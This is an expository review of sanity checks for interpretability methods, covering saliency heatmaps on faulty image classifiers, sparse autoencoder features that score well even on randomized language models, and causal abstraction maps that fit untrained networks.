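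The link was much weaker on chest X-rays. In one task, the network had to detect an enlarged heart, and 90% of the sick patients in the training set came from one source of X-rays, with the pattern reversed in the test set. In the other, it had to detect pneumonia, and the misleading clue was whether the beam had passed through the patient from the front or the back. The table gives averages over ten training runs. AUC is the chance that a sick patient gets a higher score than a healthy one, so guessing gives 0.5. Overlap is the area shared by the mask and the highlighted part of the gradient heatmap, divided by the total area they cover.

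| Training method | Heart: AUC | Heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Shuffled images | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |

On the heart task, ActDiff and GradMask improved both AUC and overlap, but using shuffled images gave the highest AUC and slightly reduced the overlap. On pneumonia, ActDiff raised the AUC from 0.20 to 0.68 but reduced the overlap, while GradMask had the best overlap but did no better than guessing. When the misleading clue was absent from the heart data, GradMask still increased the overlap from 0.48 to 0.55, but the AUC hardly changed.

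Viviano and colleagues now doubt that heatmaps can diagnose this kind of failure. Overlap measures agreement with an expert's mask, so their results do not show that the heatmaps were unfaithful. A network can pick up a misleading pattern inside the mask, and it can apply a filter learned there to similar shapes elsewhere. They also caution that their samples were small and that the shifts between training and test data were severe.

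Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, measured faithfulness separately from localization. They trained brain tumour classifiers with an added reward for GradCAM maps that move with the image when it is flipped or cropped. The highest point of the map then fell inside the tumour in 36% of scans, up from 27%. Faithfulness did not clearly improve. The new training scored better than the old on a test that restores pixels in order of importance, worse on one that deletes them, and no differently on a third. Earlier research had found that tumour type in this collection can be predicted from parts of the scan outside the tumour, so a heatmap that misses the tumour may well accurately show what the classifier used.

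### Four kinds of fault

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, introduced specific faults and checked which ones showed up in heatmaps. First, they pasted every bird in a training set onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The trained network classified empty backgrounds with 97% accuracy, and the heatmaps emphasised the background. This is the study's best result for heatmaps, and later work extends it by varying how much a network relies on a shortcut. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), the more often a planted patch appeared on training photographs of dogs, the more the network relied on it and the more attribution landed on it. *Hide and Seek* (2026) scores concepts instead of pixels, and its scores for real concepts fell as a network came to depend on a planted shortcut, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.82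 on two image collections. None of the three versions of a rival method did this reliably. In all these experiments, the researchers knew where the shortcut was.

The second fault was wrong labels on 10% of the training images. For a mislabelled image, Adebayo and colleagues compared the heatmaps from a network trained with the wrong label and one trained with the correct label. The structural similarity (SSIM) was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method, so the heatmaps were little help in finding the bad labels. As with the shuffled digits, a faithful heatmap may look the same whichever label the network has learned.

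For the third fault, they re-initialized the weights of an ImageNet classifier from the top layer down. Several methods related to Guided Backpropagation hardly responded to the loss of the higher layers, as Guided Backpropagation itself had hardly responded in the earlier tests. Pruning, which removes weights to make a network smaller, is a more realistic kind of damage. In *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*, Khalid, Saleem and colleagues (2026) pruned medical image classifiers by up to 95% and tracked their GradCAM maps. Accuracy generally fell first and furthest for rare diseases, whereas the stability and faithfulness of the heatmaps depended mainly on the method used to choose which weights to remove. The two gradient-based methods did better under heavy pruning, but those networks were also trained after pruning and the others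 were not. Light pruning can even make a heatmap look better. In *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?* (2025), integrated gradients maps became sharper with up to 30% of the weights removed, and noisier at 50% to 70%.

To test the last fault, unfamiliar input, Adebayo and colleagues gave pictures of clothing to networks trained on digits, on birds and dogs, or on ImageNet, and compared the heatmaps with those of a network trained on clothing. For the plain gradient, the SSIM between the clothing and digit networks' heatmaps was 0.70, but the rank correlation between their pixel scores was about 0.001. As with the MNIST digits, the maps looked alike although their scores were almost unrelated.

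### How people judged the faulty models

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. More than 80% had some experience with machine learning. The participants saw photographs, the predicted breeds and heatmaps made with the gradient, SmoothGrad or integrated gradients. They then rated whether the model was ready to sell, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

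The median ratings for a normal model were 4, 4 and 3 for the three methods. For a model trained on random labels they were 1, 2 and 1, and participants overwhelmingly cited its wrong predictions as their reason. They also cited predictions as their reason for rejecting a model with a re-initialized top layer and one shown breeds it had never learned.

The model that had learned backgrounds was harder to judge. Its test photographs had the same backgrounds as its training photographs, so its predictions were presumably mostly right, and the heatmaps were the main clue to the problem. Most participants noticed that the heatmaps highlighted something unexpected, but the median ratings for the three methods were 2, 2 and 3, and some people still recommended the model. With integrated gradients, its average rating was 3.05, slightly above the normal model's 2.81. With the other two methods, its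 average was well below the normal model's, so those heatmaps probably helped participants judge it. Adebayo and colleagues note that people might rely less on predictions when they cannot tell whether the answer is right.

### Right and wrong answers at a new hospital

A hospital that uses a classifier needs to know which of the classifier's answers to distrust. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on X-rays from one American hospital, then tested them on X-rays from that hospital, Stanford, and two hospitals in Hanoi. One was a convolutional network and the other a vision transformer, a newer design that processes an image as a sequence of patches. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the networks flagged were false alarms.

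The GradCAM maps of both networks passed the randomization test. After Chapagai and colleagues randomized the last layer, the average rank correlation with the original maps was 0.03 for the convolutional network and −0.13 for the transformer. They then scored each map by how strongly it concentrated on the chest and measured how often a correct flag had a higher score than a false alarm, where guessing would give 0.5.

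| Test site | Convolutional network | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Training hospital | 0.484 | 0.524 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.536 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.522 |

The network's confidence, measured by how far its output was above the threshold for a flag, scored between 0.61 and 0.69 as an error detector. Adding the heatmap score improved this by at most about 0.01, and made the detector worse for the convolutional network in Hanoi. After accounting for confidence, maps concentrated on the chest were associated with slightly more errors at the training hospital but fewer in Hanoi. Much of this reversal probably came from a different mix of diseases.

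Chapagai and colleagues tested only one property of the heatmaps, and another property might work better. But their explanation for the failure applies more widely. When the network gives a confident false positive, something in the chest has produced a high score, and the heatmap marks that spot just as it would mark a real lesion.

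## Interpretable features found in untrained language models

To study what a language model's internal activity represents, which heatmaps do not show, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rewrites the model's activations as a short list of active features. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable thing, such as Arabic text. Another language model then writes a description of each feature. If good descriptions are evidence of what a model has learned, a model that has learned nothing should yield few of them.

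### Training a sparse autoencoder

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up a vector (a list of numbers) called an embedding for each token, and every layer computes a new vector from the previous ones. The individual numbers are hard to interpret. In a one-layer model that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied in *Towards Monosemanticity*, a single unit responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A possible reason is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has units by giving each feature its own combination of units, or direction. This can work as long as few features are active at once.

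The autoencoder tries to recover these directions. From an activation vector x, its encoder computes how active each feature is, and its decoder adds up the features' directions in those amounts:

f = ReLU(W<sub>e</sub>(x − b<sub>d</sub>) + b<sub>e</sub>)

x̂ = W<sub>d</sub>f + b<sub>d</sub>

Here f has one entry per feature, usually many more than x has numbers. Each column of W<sub>d</sub> is one feature's direction, with a length of 1, and the b terms are learned offsets. Training adjusts the weights and offsets to reduce

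loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σf<sub>i</sub>

averaged over a large collection of activations. The first term measures the reconstruction error, and the second penalises activity. Suppose that x is (3, 3). Two features that point along the axes can reproduce it with an activity of 3 each, or 6 in total. One feature that points along the diagonal can reproduce it with an activity of 4.24. If such vectors are common, the autoencoder can lower its loss by giving the diagonal its own feature. Some newer designs drop the penalty and simply keep the *k* most active features for each token.

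Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 units and focused on a dictionary of 4,096 features. The loss depends only on the vectors, so an autoencoder can train just as well on vectors from a random network.

### Scoring the descriptions

A dictionary may have tens of thousands of features, too many for people to check, so automatic interpretability scoring uses language models to describe the features and check the descriptions. Bricken and colleagues showed Claude 2 up to 49 short passages with a feature's activity at each token and asked it to describe the feature. In a new session, Claude 2 received only the description and predicted the feature's activity in up to 60 other passages. The score was the rank correlation between predicted and actual activity.

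Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used a simpler task called "fuzzing". They marked the tokens on which the feature was active in some passages and other tokens in the rest. Llama 3.1 70B, which had also written the descriptions, then judged which passages were marked correctly. The score is the AUC for this judgment, so guessing again gives 0.5.

A high score means the description predicts when the feature is active. It doesn't show that the model uses the feature or that training produced it. Researchers still use such scores as evidence that a model is interpretable. In October 2026, *Sparse Transformer* compared two trained language models that predicted text equally well. It reported a score of 0.866 for the units of a model that keeps few of them active, and 0.605 for those of an ordinary model.

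### Five versions of each model

Heap and colleagues applied the idea behind the randomization test for heatmaps to Pythia, a family of public language models. They used five versions of each model, at sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

| Version | Weights | Embedding of each token |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | trained | trained |
| Re-randomized, embeddings kept | random, with the mean and variance of the trained ones | trained |
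| Re-randomized throughout | random, with the mean and variance of the trained ones | random, but the same every time the token occurs |
| Step 0 | as they were before training | as before training, and the same every time |
| Control | trained | new random noise every time the token occurs |

The researchers trained separate autoencoders on different layers of each version, using 100 million tokens of text. Each autoencoder had 64 times as many features as its input had dimensions, with 32 features active at once. They then scored 100 randomly chosen features from each autoencoder.

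The scores for the trained and randomized models overlapped heavily, while the control stayed near chance. Heap and colleagues show sixteen control features from the largest model, which scored between 0.39 and 0.57, and sixteen features from its trained version, which scored between 0.63 and 0.99. Scores rose with model size except in the control, and the gap between trained and randomized models narrowed. The largest trained model's scores fell in the later layers.

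The randomized models were also much closer to the trained one than to the control on standard measures of reconstruction. The pattern held for larger and smaller dictionaries, and for autoencoders that Heap and colleagues trained on ten times as much text. They also tried a very small autoencoder on the 1-billion-parameter model, with only twice as many features as there are numbers in the activations it reconstructs, and four features active at once. Its reconstructions were clearly worse, but its features scored about as well as those of the full-sized one. Cutting the autoencoder's training to a million tokens lowered the scores, sharply in later layers. So the score can be used to detect a badly undertrained autoencoder, even though it doesn't reveal that a language model is untrained.

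The recovered-loss score, a common measure, cannot be used to compare trained and random models. It measures how much worse the model's predictions get when the autoencoder's reconstructions replace the real activations, relative to how much worse they get when zeros replace them. A random model predicts text very badly whichever activations it gets, so the score is meaningful only for the trained model.

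### Single tokens and wider patterns

Heap and colleagues suspected that the similar scores hid different kinds of feature. For each feature, they took the passages that activated it most and added up its activity on each distinct token. If *p*<sub>t</sub> is the share that falls on token *t*, the entropy is

−Σ *p*<sub>t</sub> log *p*<sub>t</sub>

A feature's entropy is zero when a single token accounts for all its activity. In the trained models, entropy increased from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In the randomized models, entropy tended to be lower and did not increase this way, and features stayed tied to one or a few tokens.

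The table lists five of the features that Heap and colleagues sampled from the largest model. The second column gives an interpretation of the example passages, and the third gives a shortened version of the automatic description. Both re-randomized examples come from the version of the model that kept its trained embeddings.

| Version and layer | Where the feature is active | Automatic description | Entropy | Score |
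|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, 16 | numbers in European addresses | numbers that serve as identifiers | 0.414 | 0.957 |
| Trained, 28 | the name Procter & Gamble | fragments of words | 0.423 | 0.713 |
| Re-randomized, 16 | the word "record" | documents, data or achievements | 0.001 | 0.969 |
| Re-randomized, 12 | the word "hand" | body parts or objects held in the hand | 0.030 | 0.917 |
| Control, 0 | no visible pattern | suffixes, articles, prepositions and others | 0.556 | 0.503 |

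In three of the five passages for "hand", the word is part of the phrase "on the other hand". The description is therefore wrong about the meaning, but it still scores 0.917, presumably because the judge only has to look for the word. The Procter & Gamble feature has an obvious subject, but its description is vague and scores much lower. The score depends on both the feature and the model that describes it, and single words are the easiest to describe.

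Across the full samples from this model, randomized features with higher entropy generally had lower scores. The trend was weaker in the trained model, where averaging over all features hides a group that had both high entropy and high scores, such as the feature for addresses.

### What the similar scores mean

The scores are not necessarily worthless, because the autoencoder may be accurately describing a random network's activations, which do contain information about the text. Every version except the control gives a token the same embedding each time it occurs. A random network transforms "record" in a meaningless but consistent way, so later layers still retain some information about which word came in. A feature that is active on "record" correctly describes that information.

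Heap and colleagues show with a simple model why the structure survives. Suppose an input is a sum of a few active features plus noise,

x = Dz + noise

where the columns of D are the features' directions and most entries of z are zero. Multiplying by any weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + W × noise

The same few features are active, and only their directions have changed. Real networks also contain non-linear steps such as ReLU, so Heap and colleagues passed artificial data through small random networks. Autoencoders could represent the outputs with few active features, and could do so nearly as well when the inputs were plain noise, so a random network may also add sparse structure of its own. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in language models. As a control, they fed noise through a trained network, and the judge could not match the resulting features to their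 descriptions. This suggests that sparse structure alone is not enough for a high score.

The first reading is therefore right that a high average score is poor evidence that the features reflect anything learned in training. It is wrong about other inferences, because the scores do separate both kinds of network from the control and can be accurate about individual features. Heap and colleagues also did not find that the explanations stayed the same. They compared the average grades of two sets of descriptions, whereas a heatmap test compares two explanations of the same image. The averages can agree even if one set consists of single words and the other partly of wider patterns.

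The paper's change of title reflects this shift. The first version was called *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, and the version for the 2026 ICLR conference was called *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. Transformers are the type of network behind these language models. The new title is about the metrics instead of the autoencoders, and the new abstract limits the similarity to "many settings". Both versions recommend that researchers run their methods on random models as a control, an idea that others have developed into significance tests against null models.

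Bricken and colleagues had already tested a random model in 2023, and people sometimes cite their result as contrary evidence. They shuffled the entries within each weight matrix of their one-layer model and trained an autoencoder on the result. The random model's median feature scored higher on the automatic measure than the trained model's. Many of the random model's features were active on a single token, such as "span" or "file", which made them trivial to score. Among the remaining features, the trained model's scored higher, while the random model's scored about as poorly as individual units. Bricken and colleagues could find no sensible interpretation for the random model's remaining features. People who rated the features by hand also gave the trained model's higher ratings.

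Part of that advantage came from testing a feature's effect on the model's output, which the automatic score does not measure. Bricken and colleagues asked Claude 2 whether the words a feature makes more likely would plausibly come next, given the feature's description. The median share of correct judgements was 0.74 for the trained model's features and 0.5, the chance level, for the random model's. A random model was bound to fail because its output weights have no connection with meaning. But the test uses information the autoencoder never received in training, so success in a trained model is evidence about the model and not only about the text.

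Heap and colleagues also cite a contrary result from models trained on board games, where autoencoders did worse on random weights than on trained ones. The task probably explains the difference. Whether there is a knight on f3 depends on the moves so far and can't be read from any single token in the game record, so nothing would cause a random network to keep track of it.

### Randomizing the autoencoder instead of the model

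*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., February 2026) is easy to confuse with the work on random models, but it uses trained language models, Google's Gemma-2-2B and Meta's Llama-3-8B. The researchers instead fixed parts of the autoencoder at random values, trained the rest, and compared it with a fully trained autoencoder.

The first test used artificial data made from 3,200 known feature directions in a 100-dimensional space. When all features were equally common, three of the four autoencoder designs explained about 67% of the variance in the data but found almost none of the true directions. BatchTopK, for example, came close to only three. The fourth design, TopK, found 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, all four explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK found 43% of the directions and the others only 7% to 9%, so an autoencoder can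 evidently rebuild its input well without finding most of the true directions.

The experiments on real language models use three restricted autoencoders. In the frozen decoder, the directions are random and stay fixed, and only the encoder learns when to use them. In the frozen encoder, the weights are random and largely fix when each feature is active, while the thresholds and the decoder learn. In the soft-frozen decoder, the directions start random and can change, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

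The table gives results for BatchTopK on the twelfth layer of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three runs. Explained variance is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than using the average activation every time. Probing measures how accurately the single best feature identifies a concept, such as a profession or a sentiment, where guessing would score 0.5. Editing tests whether changing features can switch the model's answer for Paris's country to Japan while leaving its answer for the city's language as French.

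| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |

Korznikov and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that the restricted versions match fully trained autoencoders. The frozen decoder comes closest in the probing column and the soft-frozen decoder comes closest in the editing column, so no single restricted version does well throughout. In 30 comparisons across layers, models and designs, the fully trained autoencoder was significantly better every time on explained variance, 21 times on probing and 20 times on editing.

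The editing score also has a high floor, because it averages success at changing the target fact with success at leaving other facts alone, and an edit that does nothing should succeed completely at the second. On Llama-3-8B, one frozen decoder explained none of the variance and performed at chance on probing, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, against 0.527 for the fully trained version. If the floor is about 0.5 on Gemma too, the frozen decoder's 0.554 is only a quarter of the way from the floor to the fully trained autoencoder's score.

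The soft-frozen decoder makes the best case for their conclusion, but it is less random than it sounds. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any of its 73,728 starting directions lying within the permitted distance of a given true feature is below 10<sup>−315</sup>. But a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can be written as

0.8 × (starting direction) + 0.6 × (any direction at right angles to it)

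The second part is trainable, so a feature that starts with no resemblance to the true direction can reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it. A stricter limit of 0.95 reduces this to 0.31. Under that limit, the probing score fell only from 0.659 to 0.637 and the editing score from 0.728 to 0.681, which is better evidence that neither test requires accurate directions.

The soft-frozen decoder scored 0.88 on automatic interpretability, and the fully trained autoencoder scored 0.90. GPT-4o-mini wrote a description of each feature and then judged whether each of 100 passages, half of which activated the feature, would do so. The soft-frozen version's high score is expected because the test depends on when a feature is active, which is determined by the encoder, and that version has a fully trained encoder. With the encoder frozen, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7. The automatic score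 is therefore sensitive to randomness in the encoder, which it tests, though some random encoder weights still produced features with sensible descriptions.

The scores are at least repeatable. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran the automatic scoring five times on the same autoencoder and got an average of 0.839 with a standard deviation of 0.004. But among four variants of one autoencoder design, each trained three times, the differences in this score could not be distinguished from noise. Two other standard measures, which remove features and record the effect on simple classifiers, did worse. With 500 features removed at a time, their scores fell as the autoencoder trained, so it scored higher before it had learned anything.

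## Matching an algorithm to a model that cannot do the task

A feature description predicts when a direction in the network is active, but not how the network uses it. Causal abstraction, which compares a network with a simpler algorithm, also tests how the network uses its internal states. A researcher proposes an algorithm, changes one of its intermediate values, makes what should be the corresponding change inside the network, and checks whether both give the same new output. Agreement seems like strong evidence that the network reaches its answers the way the algorithm does. If it is, a network that cannot do a task should not match an algorithm that can.

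### One swap, step by step

A common test case is indirect object identification. A short text introduces two people, one of them gives something to the other, and the model has to predict the recipient. In one example, Juana and Kristi find a mango at a bar, and the model should complete "Kristi gave it to" with "Juana".

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, studied an algorithm that does this task with a single inner variable. If A is the first person named and B is the second, the variable records whether the names follow the pattern ABAB, where A gives something to B, or ABBA, where B gives something to A. The algorithm outputs B for ABAB and A for ABBA. The text about the mango follows ABBA, so the algorithm outputs Juana.

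A swap needs two texts: the base, which is the text about Juana and Kristi, and a second text called the source. Suppose the source introduces Tom and Anna, and then Tom gives something to Anna, which makes the pattern ABAB.

1. Run the algorithm on the source and note the value of its variable, ABAB.
2. Run the algorithm on the base, but replace the variable's value with ABAB. The output is now the base's second name, Kristi.
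3. Run the network on both texts. At the place where it might store the pattern, copy the source's activations into the base's run, and let the network finish.
4. Count the swap as a success if the network outputs Kristi.

The different names make the test more demanding, because if the copied activations contained the source's answer instead of its pattern, they would push the network towards answering "Anna".

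Interchange-intervention accuracy, or swap accuracy for short, is the share of swaps for which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts. A perfect match scores 1, and guessing between two names scores about 0.5.

### Finding where the network stores the value

Early studies assigned each variable of the algorithm to its own group of units and tried many groupings. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show how this can fail, using a network with two units. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1, and it should output "true" only if both are 1. It computes

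h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

and outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. The proposed algorithm keeps each input in its own variable and then combines them. Let the base be (0, 1) and the source (1, 1). Giving the first variable its value from the source should change the output to "true". But copying h₁ from the source gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, which is still "false", because each unit carries some information about both inputs. Rotating the pair (h₁, h₂) by 20 degrees produces new coordinates that equal x₁ and x₂. Copying the first of these and rotating back gives a sum of 1.88, and the output is "true".

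Distributed alignment search, which Geiger and colleagues introduced, finds such rotations automatically. An alignment map φ converts a layer's activations into new coordinates. The researcher replaces some of the base's coordinates with the source's, and the inverse of φ converts the result back into activations:

h<sub>new</sub> = φ<sup>−1</sup>(some coordinates of φ(h<sub>source</sub>), the rest of φ(h<sub>base</sub>))

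Training adjusts the map until the network's outputs after swaps agree with the algorithm's as often as possible. The network's own weights stay fixed.

Geiger and colleagues applied this to a three-layer network that receives two pairs of objects and outputs "true" if both pairs match or neither does. They compared three algorithms that all solve the task but store different intermediate values. The table gives the best swap accuracies for a network with 16 units per layer, using the largest swaps they tried.

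| What the algorithm stores | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| whether each pair matches | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| whether the first pair matches | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| the first object | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

The first algorithm reached at most 0.73 without a rotation. With a rotation, the method appeared to show which algorithm the network used and in which layer.

Geiger and colleagues also ran the search on random networks, whose answers were no better than chance. Swap accuracy stayed at chance in small networks but rose once the layers were far wider than the 16-number input. They attribute the rise to wider layers giving the search more random structure to exploit. They still concluded that the method could not construct entirely new behaviour from such structure.

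### A theorem about unrestricted maps

The definition of causal abstraction does not require φ to be a rotation, only to be reversible. Sutter and colleagues prove that if φ can be any reversible function, any algorithm for a task matches any network perfectly on swaps between inputs, provided that five assumptions hold:

- The possible inputs can be put in a numbered list, even if it never ends. This is true of texts and digital images.
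- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, there are activations that would lead to each possible answer.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to give each of the algorithm's variables its own unit and leave at least one spare in every layer.
- The network solves the task.

The two texts about friends show how the proof works. The map first gives every text new coordinates, chosen so that each coordinate alone identifies the whole text. This is possible because there are far more real numbers than texts. Copying one coordinate from Tom's text into Juana's produces a combination that identifies both texts and that no single text produces. For this swap, the algorithm outputs Kristi. Since the combination occurs only after a swap, the map can convert it back into any activations not already in use, including some that make the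 network output Kristi. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist. Small changes to them don't change the answer, so there are enough for every combination to have its own.

In this construction, the map detects the pattern and determines the name, and the network only has to turn the resulting activations into an output. The theorem doesn't cover a network that can't do the task, because its outputs would already differ from the algorithm's on texts without a swap. The proof needs the fifth assumption to rule this out, but the step that handles swaps doesn't depend on the network's ability to do the task. Sutter and colleagues call the construction a form of extreme overfitting. It proves that a suitable map exists, but not that training on a limited number of examples could find it.

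### Matches in networks that cannot do the task

Their experiments go beyond the theorem by training the maps on data and including networks that cannot do the task. Instead of a rotation, they use a small reversible neural network, which becomes more powerful with more layers or units.

The first experiments used the task of the two pairs. For a trained network, the first two algorithms in the table matched almost perfectly in every layer, so the differences between layers disappeared. The earlier evidence about where the network stores its variables therefore depended on the restriction to rotations. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that agreement under interventions does not by itself show where a system represents each variable. For a randomly initialized network, the most powerful map reached over 80% swap accuracy in the first layer.

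The third algorithm, which stores the first object, was an exception. Its accuracy stayed near 50% with every kind of map, even on a trained network. The map's accuracy on its own training swaps exceeded 99% when Sutter and colleagues used only 1,000 swaps, but did not exceed 55% when they used 1.28 million. The map could memorise a few swaps, but was probably too small to fit the complicated function that the proof describes.

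They also trained networks to use a chosen algorithm. These networks received three pairs of objects and had to output "true" if the second pair matched and at least one other pair did too. One algorithm works out whether the first and second pairs both match and whether the second and third both match, then checks whether either is true. Another works out whether the second pair matches and whether at least one of the others does, then checks whether both are true. The two algorithms always give the same answer. When a network was trained to store the first algorithm's intermediate values in its second layer, linear maps matched that layer to the first algorithm perfectly and to the second with an accuracy of about 0.75. With non-linear maps, the difference almost disappeared, so researchers could not have used them to tell which algorithm the network had been trained to use.

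The experiments on language models tested Pythia models of four sizes on the task with two names. Only the two larger models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned the task. Before any training, all four matched the algorithm perfectly. The two smaller models, with 31 million and 70 million parameters, never learned the task but still matched the algorithm after training, though less accurately than before. Sutter and colleagues suggest that the activations of small models become too alike late in training for the map to extract the necessary information.

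The same thing happened in versions of the 410-million-parameter model saved during training. The model started to become competent at around step 3,000, but an eight-layer map fitted the algorithm almost perfectly at every step, including step 0. A four-layer map did nearly as well, apart from a dip at step 1,000, when the model may have been predicting common words and mostly ignoring the context. The researchers repeated a simpler version of the experiment on five other training runs of the same model. In one run, they found no good match even though the model had learned the task, and they suspect they hadn't trained the map well enough.

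### Linear maps and new names

Linear maps, by contrast, came close to a perfect match for the 410-million-parameter model only at the end of training. Until then, their swap accuracy followed roughly the same course as the model's own accuracy. Maps with one or two layers fell in between, fitting perfectly from some point during training onwards. In the network for the two pairs, the simpler maps also improved as the network learned. So swap accuracy does track the model's competence when the map is restricted, and making the map more flexible removes that relationship.

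The connection is not exact even for linear maps. Swap accuracy with these maps was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy on the task, which Sutter and colleagues take as a sign that a linear map may also learn part of the task itself. They are inclined to believe that the trained model stores the pattern linearly, but admit they cannot justify this formally.

Testing on new names also separates trained from random models. A map that has found the pattern variable should work for any two people. The main experiments used new texts for testing, so the maps could not have succeeded just by memorising whole texts, as the map in the proof does. But the same names appeared in training and testing. When the researchers tested on entirely different names, non-linear maps no longer matched the random 410-million-parameter model. They still matched the trained one perfectly, and linear maps also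 did reasonably well on it.

The map for the random model had presumably learned to recognise particular names. The autoencoder experiments showed that random networks preserve information about which words they received, and a powerful map could use that information to identify the recipient. Sutter and colleagues mention only the failure in their main discussion, but the contrast is more important because it suggests that an explanation can depend on what the model has learned even when the map is non-linear, provided that the map cannot pass the test by memorising names. The evidence comes from only one task and one layer of one model.

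### How much freedom to allow

Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that a network stores in some other form, and they assume part of what they want to find out. If they allow every reversible map, any algorithm fits the network. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma, and they know of no principled way to choose a point in between. They recommend linear maps when there is reason to expect that the network stores variables linearly, and otherwise some trade-off between the map's complexity and its accuracy. Researchers had earlier disputed the same question about probes, small classifiers that read information from activations, and never settled it.

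How serious the dilemma is depends on how often networks store variables non-linearly. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, cite small networks that do so when they learn to repeat sequences of symbols. But at the time they knew of no pretrained large language model in which a variable with a causal role had a non-linear form. A practical argument for linearity is that later layers can easily read information in that form.

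Geiger, Harding and Icard connect the theorem with an older problem in philosophy. Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) argued that under loose enough rules for matching physical states to computational ones, almost anything implements any computation. The reply is that a system implements an algorithm only relative to a class of permitted maps. The choice of class should depend on what we want from the explanation, and they think the best way to study that choice is through generalization and prediction. The experiment with new names is a simple test of that kind.

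They also list three conditions for saying that part of a system represents something. The part must carry information about that thing, the system must use the information to perform the task, and it must be possible for the representation to be wrong. A random Pythia model doesn't perform the task, so it fails the second condition no matter how well a map fits.

The third condition matters for explaining errors. Suppose the network for the two pairs treats two different objects as the same and gives the wrong answer. If the algorithm otherwise fits the network well, we can explain the error by saying that the variable for that pair had the wrong value. But a more complicated algorithm with this mistake built in would match the network even better, so we would choose it if we judged by swap accuracy alone. The network's answer would then not count as a mistake, because the algorithm would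 give the same answer. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest that the simpler algorithm may still be the better explanation, for example because simpler algorithms tend to be more useful for prediction.

Another proposal is to restrict the algorithms instead of the maps. *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability* recommends taking candidate algorithms from established linguistic rules, such as those for how words change form. That would exclude many arbitrary hypotheses, but the algorithm for Juana and Kristi is already sensible, and it still matched untrained models.

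### Nearly linear maps can mislead too

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, November 2026) showed that allowing only linear maps is not enough either. It starts from a nonsensical rule in which the gender of a sentence's subject determines whether the verb is singular or plural, so "the man" takes "is" and "the woman" takes "are". A competent model of English doesn't follow this rule. But it may have one direction that distinguishes men from women and another that controls the verb, and a linear map can join the two.

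A small example shows how. Let g be −1 for a man and 1 for a woman, and let the model ignore it. Let n control the verb, with "are" as the output if n is positive. Both subjects are singular, so n is −1 for both. Now define new coordinates

u = g

v = n − 2g

For the man, u is −1 and v is 1. For the woman, u is 1. Copying the woman's u into the man's run leaves v at 1, and converting back gives n = v + 2u = 3. The output changes from "is" to "are", as the nonsensical rule predicts, although the model never used gender to choose the verb. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call such a combination a parasite feature. They prove that invertible linear maps can produce a perfect match in this way if the two directions exist and the activations are far enough apart. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

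They then looked for parasite features in real models, using a rotation followed by an invertible linear map on two of the resulting coordinates. In a one-billion-parameter Pythia model, swaps through this map strongly shifted the verb according to the subject's gender. Rotations alone had some effect but did not match the rule consistently. So even with a nearly linear map, researchers can find an algorithm for a task the model does not perform.

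Unlike that rule, the second example is a plausible hypothesis about addition. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens. If a model stores this carry as a variable, replacing it with the carry from 18 + 11, which is zero, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Earlier work using rotations had failed to find the carry in Llama-3.1-8B, although the model gets over 99% of such sums right. The slightly freer map found it with high swap accuracy.

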